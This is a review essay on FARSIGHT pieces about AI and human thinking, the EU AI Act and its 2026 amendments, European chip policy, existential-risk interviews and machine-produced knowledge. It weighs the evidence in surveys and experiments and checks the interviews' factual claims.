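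These examples show that a tool can weaken the skill it replaces, but not that the exchange is a bad one. Few people would give up writing to remember as well as the orators did. It is harder to tell whether AI replaces something more general than memory for speeches or routes, such as the ability to judge whether an argument is any good, and we can't settle that from history.

Petersen then gives the best reply to these worries. In what is usually called the extended mind view, some philosophers hold that the mind extends beyond the body into the tools a person uses. On this view, AI adds to human thinking as the camera and the word processor did, and the brain may use the freed capacity for something else.

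Petersen doesn't mention an awkward consequence of the reply. If a chatbot is part of someone's mind, the company that runs it can change part of that mind overnight, or charge more for the chatbot. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, accepts that tools can extend thinking but insists on separately measuring what the person can do without them. A team may perform better with AI while its members become less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

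As a remedy, Petersen suggests "new structures of managed restraints, however those might look". These might mean a ban in some places, but they don't have to. People would accept some scarcity when learning and value the process of making something over the product. The practical example is Sweden, where schools have brought back textbooks, handwriting and quiet reading after children's reading comprehension fell between 2016 and 2021. Petersen admits that it is difficult to blame digital teaching for the fall. ChatGPT cannot have caused it, because it had not yet been released.

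### The survey behind the essay

Petersen's main evidence that AI harms thinking is a study in the journal *Societies*, Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025). It concerns cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, to a tool. Gerlich recruited people in the United Kingdom through social media, analysed 666 questionnaire responses and interviewed 50 participants. Nearly half of the 666 respondents had doctorates, so they were far from typical of the population.

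The questions don't match the essay's subject very well. Gerlich measured AI use by asking about tools such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and no question named ChatGPT or any other chatbot. The offloading questions were about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices. Gerlich says the critical thinking measure draws partly on an established test, but the eight published questions ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources, so someone who overrates their own care would score well.

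Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. The paper gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 24 percent for the first figure and 46 percent for the second.

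In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction*, because one table was an accidental copy of another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected. The corrected paper still has both correlations, and it reports the same figures for the effect of education on critical thinking and on "deep thinking activities". The table that is supposed to show the effect of AI use on critical thinking has no row for AI use. These errors are a good reason not to rely on the size of the main finding, though they don't prove the finding wrong.

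Even a flawless survey of this kind couldn't show that AI weakens thinking. People who dislike checking sources may turn to AI because it saves them the trouble, in which case the weak habits came first. Something else could also affect both. Participants with more education used AI less and scored higher, with correlations of −0.34 and 0.34. Removing the part of the relationship that education accounts for gives

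(−0.49 − (−0.34 × 0.34)) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.42.

So education explains only a little of the relationship in these data. But the same calculation is impossible for traits Gerlich didn't measure, such as curiosity, and it can't show whether the AI use or the habits came first.

Petersen is careful at first and calls the result "a possible association". The essay then wrongly says that the study concerns short-term effects of AI use, though Gerlich questioned people only once and measured no change over time. A few lines later Petersen goes further and writes, "As AI grows more capable, our own capabilities shrink", a claim that nothing in the survey supports.

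### What experiments have found

An experiment can test the claim by randomly giving AI to some people and not others. The two groups should be alike on average in education, curiosity and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the AI. Two experiments published in 2026 did this and got opposite results.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the largest, everyone first solved three easy fraction problems alone. One group then did eleven more with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while the other did them unaided. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same last three problems.

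In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students in half of the rooms could use ChatGPT or similar tools. All the students then took a test without any help, and another a week later.

| Unaided score | AI available earlier | No AI |
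|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, larger experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |
| Contractor and Reyes, test the same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Test a week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The larger experiment fixed this by basing exclusions on problems done without AI, and the gap shrank to six points. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though in the larger experiment this difference could easily be due to chance.

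Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In the fractions experiments, AI could do the same exercise that people would soon have to do alone, so those who let it got less practice. Their pay also didn't depend on correct answers, and some may have stopped trying when they lost access to AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their payment. Students with AI spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and most used ChatGPT to explain things.

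How people used AI seems to matter in both studies. In the larger fractions experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. The undergraduates who had AI write for them did no better than the control group on the essay a week later. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because people chose how to use the AI, and probably fewer than ten undergraduates had it write for them.

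Neither experiment shows what years of daily use do to a person's judgement. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the AI, and Contractor and Reyes waited only a week.

The best support for Petersen's "managed restraints" comes from a trial, described by Riva and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor got 48 percent better grades in practice, then did 17 percent worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the loss. The trial's researchers decided which kind of help students got, so the students' own habits can't explain the difference.

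## Technology companies, existential risk and knowledge, 2025 and 2026

Governments, like students, can lose a skill by letting a machine do the work. The Dutch politician Marietje Schaake makes this argument in FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup*, an interview by Peter Hesseldahl that first appeared in the Danish publication Mandag Morgen. FARSIGHT translated and edited it, and the podcast ran it on 10 March 2025. Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, then moved to Stanford University and wrote a book that shares its title with the interview. (Hesseldahl first introduces her as a sitting member of the parliament, then says she left in 2019.)

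### How a state loses control

Schaake worries that public authorities buy systems that help decide who gets parole, who has an operation first or which target a drone attacks, often without being able to see how the systems reach their results. She argues that the more central functions the state hands over in this way, the more control it loses, along with the "competencies necessary to understand how these systems function".

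The loss of skill makes the loss of control hard to reverse. Suppose a city buys a private system to rank applications for housing. In the first year, its caseworkers can spot a bad ranking because they used to rank applications themselves. Fifteen years later, most of them have retired, and the city may have to rely on the seller to tell it whether the system is fair.

Schaake calls this a "coup". In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she told Hendrix (2024) that she means a power grab by companies or an erosion of democratic governments' power. She includes little-known firms that make spyware, chips or data centres. The word fits some of this badly, since a coup is a seizure of power and most of these governments signed contracts willingly. That makes her remedies more workable, because a government can change the terms of its next contract.

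The interview has no example of an authority that lost a skill and couldn't recover it. Schaake's anecdote, in which Meta's chatbot BlenderBot called her a terrorist, shows that chatbots make things up, which is a different problem. An event two months later fits her argument better. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was under American sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. The court depended on Microsoft but could still leave, since it decided later that year to replace the company's office software with a German open-source package.

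### Her remedies and their price

Schaake wants binding rules for AI and compares them with the rules for medicines and transport, which private companies also provide. She also wants public authorities to use their buying power as some of the technology companies' biggest customers, for example by refusing to buy systems that discriminate, leak data or hide how they reach decisions.

This second remedy doesn't need a new law, but it does need buyers who can tell whether a seller's answers are true, and Schaake thinks the state is losing such people. As a partial solution, she suggested to Hendrix that parliaments set up a hub of technical experts, much like their legal services. Hospitals and city councils would need something similar.

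The most ambitious proposal is a public European "stack", a set of software and infrastructure for basic functions such as payments, healthcare and government. Hesseldahl asks whether private companies are better at building such systems. "Definitely," Schaake replies, and she would let them do it under public rules. She thinks the most urgent task is to create European alternatives to American services, with more investment and easier access to capital, because talented Europeans often leave for the United States to find funding.

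Hesseldahl also asks whether regulation will cost Europe a lot, since companies without the newest technology may fall behind and start-ups may leave. Schaake accepts that "we will pay a price", but neither estimates it. Her main reassurance is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model performed about as well as American ones with fewer resources. This shows that newcomers can compete, but not that they can do so under regulation. The low training cost DeepSeek published also left out its earlier research and the price of its chips.

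Her argument that American companies are posturing when they threaten to leave Europe is stronger. Hesseldahl mentions Sam Altman's threat to pull OpenAI out as if it were part of the companies' new boldness under Donald Trump, but Altman made it in May 2023 and took it back within days. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU ten days after the podcast episode, though about a year after the wide American release. Meta had paused the launch over privacy law, so regulation did delay the assistant for European users.

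Schaake finds it strange that companies blame delays on unclear rules, because the law makes "very clear what the obligations are". But the obligations were not yet clear for the companies she was talking about. She was still helping to draft the code of practice that would explain their duties under the EU's AI Act. She had also told Hendrix that she would prefer laws based on broad principles, with more discretion for regulators. Such laws would go out of date more slowly, but companies would know less in advance about what they had to do.

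Schaake wanted the EU to show that it could retaliate against American tariffs, for example by shutting American companies out of public contracts. The EU had the powers to retaliate but didn't use them in the summer of 2025, when it accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports, so a threat to use them may not be credible.

### The AI Act since the interview

Hesseldahl writes that the AI Act came into effect in January 2025, but it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its first bans applied from 2 February 2025. The bans are also narrower than the interview suggests. The Act prohibits political profiling only when it uses biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's political opinions, and the police may still use live facial recognition in some serious cases.

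The EU then amended the law before most of it applied. The European Parliament approved the amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, on 16 June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents them as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, now lists the law as taking full effect in 2028.

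| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

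Schaake had asked whether Europe's lawmakers would "allow a weakening of these principles". They kept the principles but postponed many of the duties. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that high-risk systems will still need risk management, good data and human oversight, but 16 months later than planned. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the amendments reduce the burden on smaller organisations and extend the restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

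The delay affects the uses of AI that worry Schaake most. The AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or predict whether a prisoner will reoffend as high-risk, so Europeans must wait until December 2027 for its protections in those cases. The Act exempts military systems, so it will not cover the drones on her list even then.

Raposo (2026) criticises the Act from the other side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they only postpone the requirements. Raposo and Schaake want opposite things from the law, but the delay satisfies neither of them. A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late.

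The code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) came out on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. Schaake had predicted that AI companies "won't help create or respect legal boundaries". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and Meta refused. Judging by the signatures, she was too pessimistic about most of the large companies. Whether they respect the rules is harder to judge, because the EU's AI Office only gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

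Schaake told Hendrix in September 2024 that it would take five to ten years to know whether Europe's technology laws had worked. Five years after that interview, the main high-risk rules will have applied for less than two years. She also doubted that any of these laws dealt adequately with the companies' power. The amendments don't change that, since a hospital can comply fully with the AI Act and still be unable to run without its supplier.

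### Chips and computing power

A European stack would also need computers, and Europe makes few of the chips that AI depends on. Caitlin van Bommel interviews Chris Miller, author of the history *Chip War*, in FARSIGHT's *Silicon Futures*, which comes from Issue 14 and ran on the podcast on 12 August 2025. Europe has one indispensable company, ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC prints most of those chips in Taiwan. Miller estimates in his book that the world would produce 37 percent less computing power in the year after losing Taiwan's factories.

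The EU's answer is the European Chips Act, which is supposed to bring more than €43 billion of investment. (Van Bommel writes that the European Parliament adopted it in April 2023, but that was when negotiators reached a deal, and the parliament voted in July.) Miller doubts that this is enough, because chip factories are only economical at a very large scale. TSMC alone invested about $40 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the Chips Act is meant to raise by 2030.

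Miller would rather Europe concentrate on what it already does well: printing machines, materials and specialised chips. He worries more about innovation, because Europe has very capable researchers but lacks the other things new companies need. He thinks more independent defence supply chains would take ten years of investment and a common European strategy.

Events have supported Chris Miller's doubts about building factories. In July 2025 Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, Germany, that was meant to be the centrepiece of the European plan. In *The Next Silicon Decade*, Mike Miller (2026) blames the habit of copying the United States and Taiwan with large subsidies for single sites. Europe has no giant cloud companies to buy the most advanced chips, and a foreign investor can withdraw. The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*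 also describes the EU's goal of making 20 percent of the world's chips as increasingly out of reach. The think tank recommends becoming a partner that other countries can't replace, which is close to Chris Miller's advice.

ASML is irreplaceable, which gives Europe something to bargain with, but the United States also has leverage over the company. Its most advanced machines contain American technology, and the Dutch government has restricted its exports to China under American pressure.

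The EU plans to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. The University of Copenhagen reported in June 2026 that Denmark wanted to host one, and argued that the plans need political decisions as well as investment in technology. The Commission plans to put around 100,000 advanced chips at each site, and almost all of them would have to come from American designers and Asian factories. A gigafactory would not protect Europe from a blockade of Taiwan or an American export ban, but it could give Europe some of the control Schaake wants, because European authorities would decide who may use it and under what rules.

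### Existential risk on the podcast

In 2025 the podcast also interviewed three researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. On 4 February it ran "Visiting Sweden's Superfuturist", recorded in Stockholm with Anders Sandberg, who had defended longtermism against Émile Torres in the magazine a year earlier. Sandberg now works at the Mimir Centre for Long-Term Futures Research, and FARSIGHT lists AI's existential risks first among the episode's topics. On 26 February the podcast interviewed his colleague Karim Jebari in "Futurism Has Become Reactionary". Jebari, who studies transhumanism, space and climate change among other subjects, thinks futurism has begun to look backwards.

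The third guest, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, appeared twice. "Catastrophising Collapse" (25 June) is about how to avoid the end of the world and why "techno-utopianists" may bring a global disaster closer. Kemp returned on 29 October to discuss the book *Goliath's Curse* in "The History and Future of Societal Collapse w/ Luke Kemp". FARSIGHT advertises that episode with the question of whether a collapse is always bad for "the 99%".

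Kemp outlined the book's theory on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2025). In this theory, power tends to attract more power, so societies that begin fairly equal become unequal and hierarchical, and at a high level of inequality they become unstable and start to collapse. At Stanford the following spring, Kemp argued that ordinary people should have more say over the technologies that shape their future, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026).

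This is close to Schaake's position, but with higher stakes. The historical pattern doesn't settle much about AI, however. People could flee to the hills when an early state became too unequal, and nobody knows whether a government or company with very capable AI would be less stable than such a state or much more stable.

Sandberg puts more weight on the technology itself. In the Swedish essay *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), he urges decision-makers to take the warnings from the heads of AI companies seriously. Schaake also cites these warnings, although she distrusts the people who give them, and she tells Hesseldahl that "few people disagree" about the risk from ever more sophisticated models. That overstates the agreement, since some prominent AI researchers think talk of human extinction is baseless. The warnings are also ambiguous evidence,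 because a company may be honestly admitting a danger or telling investors how powerful its product is.

If the main danger is AI that escapes human control, a government might prefer to have a few laboratories under close supervision, because they are easier to watch than hundreds, but those few laboratories are the problem if the main danger is people who control too much of the AI. Kemp's demand for more public say fits either case, since voters could insist on strict limits for a small number of companies. A public say would not be enough, though, if people badly wanted the products and underestimated the risk.

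### The institute's AGI roundtable

Outside the magazine, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies has discussed the same subject in *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, which presents a survey of its Foresight Practitioners Network about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey covered how well prepared the members' organisations were, how much they knew and how futurists should deal with the uncertainty. Bugge Holm Hansen, the institute's head of technology, and Sofie Hvitved, its head of media, then discussed the results with David Jonker, who runs a research centre at the software company SAP.

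Whereas Kemp and the podcast's hosts set out to discuss how to avoid a catastrophe, the institute uses the roundtable to ask how futurists can talk about AGI without getting lost in "speculative extremes" or losing their relevance to business. It describes one extreme as a new era of intelligence and automation, and the other as a force that could surpass human control.

A consultant has good reason to ask this, because a client who hears only about extinction may not know what to do next. But a scenario's usefulness to a company is unrelated to its likelihood. An outcome near one end of the range may be more probable than one in the middle, and a futurist who leaves out the ends to keep the discussion practical is implicitly making a forecast. The survey doesn't show how likely the outcomes are either, because membership of the network comes with a paid partnership and the answers mostly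 reflect the views of the institute's customers.

### Knowledge outside the head

Van Bommel's "The Shape of Knowledge to Come", published online on 14 November 2025 and in Issue 15 of FARSIGHT, is about what happens to human knowledge when machines produce and store more of it. Peter Hesseldahl had already raised a similar idea in "The New Human", on the podcast in September, saying that digital networks increasingly resemble an external brain.

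Van Bommel builds on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who used "primary retention" for what a person experiences, "secondary retention" for what they remember of it, and "tertiary retention" for the memory that people keep in tools, texts and media. Stiegler feared that this external memory would begin to shape what people experience. For example, someone who describes themselves in a job application to satisfy an automated filter may come to see themselves in the filter's terms.

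Applicants also flattered human recruiters, but recruiters have different tastes. Thousands of employers may use the same filter, which pushes every applicant in the same direction.

Van Bommel sees something similar in language, and writes that chatbots teach the world a universal style without nuance or cultural detail. The article cites no measurements of this. In September 2026, University of Copenhagen researchers warned of "knowledge collapse" after finding that chatbots expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does. Their finding is about what people read and doesn't show that people have begun to write or think alike.

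The article also warns that models will inevitably learn from some text that other models wrote, and that AI may then, like a snake, begin "to eat its own tail". Models have deteriorated in experiments where each one learns only from the output of the one before. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this, and AI companies now use machine-written training data on purpose, so the danger is mainly for careless developers.

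The article's hopeful example is Galaxy Zoo, which since 2007 has asked the public to classify galaxies in telescope images. Van Bommel credits the project with millions of volunteers, but in its first year about 150,000 people made more than 50 million classifications. The volunteers' answers trained Zoobot, a program the project added in 2023. Zoobot sorts the easy galaxies in bulk, and people classify the strange ones. Van Bommel connects this to the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins' "distributed cognition", the idea that groups solve problems by spreading the thinking across people and tools.

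Leaving the hard cases to people works as long as people can still do them. If Zoobot sorts 900,000 of a million galaxies, a new volunteer starts with the 100,000 most difficult and gets little practice on ordinary ones. This is harmless in a hobby, but in medical imaging, which van Bommel also presents as a success, a hospital would have to train its doctors on easy scans that no longer need a doctor. Schaake's argument about public authorities also applies here, although van Bommel gives questions of control only a sentence near the end.

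Control matters most in another of the article's examples, Sam Altman's World. The company scans people's irises with a silver "Orb" and gives them digital proof that they are human, which they may need as AI accounts multiply. Van Bommel says the aim is an identity free from the influence of any single state. But that identity would depend on a company instead, and Altman, its co-founder, also runs OpenAI, one of the firms that make the proof necessary. Schaake would probably consider this part of the coup she describes.

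FARSIGHT returned to the worry about sameness on 26 March 2026 in "Technological Tipping Points and the LinkedInification of Identity", a podcast interview with Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University. The magazine describes the interview as covering sudden shifts, technological risk and the "accelerating LinkedInification of human expression". The next two episodes, on 1 and 7 April, were about the dispersal of power between states and the risk of global collapse.

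The institute has kept writing about AI outside the magazine. In its 2026 report, *Exploring the Futures of Technology 2.0*, it tells organisations that "the real risk in 2026 is not about moving too slowly" but about perfecting a way of working that may become less relevant. To act on that warning, or to check later whether it was right, a manager would need to know which way of working it refers to and when that might become less relevant.
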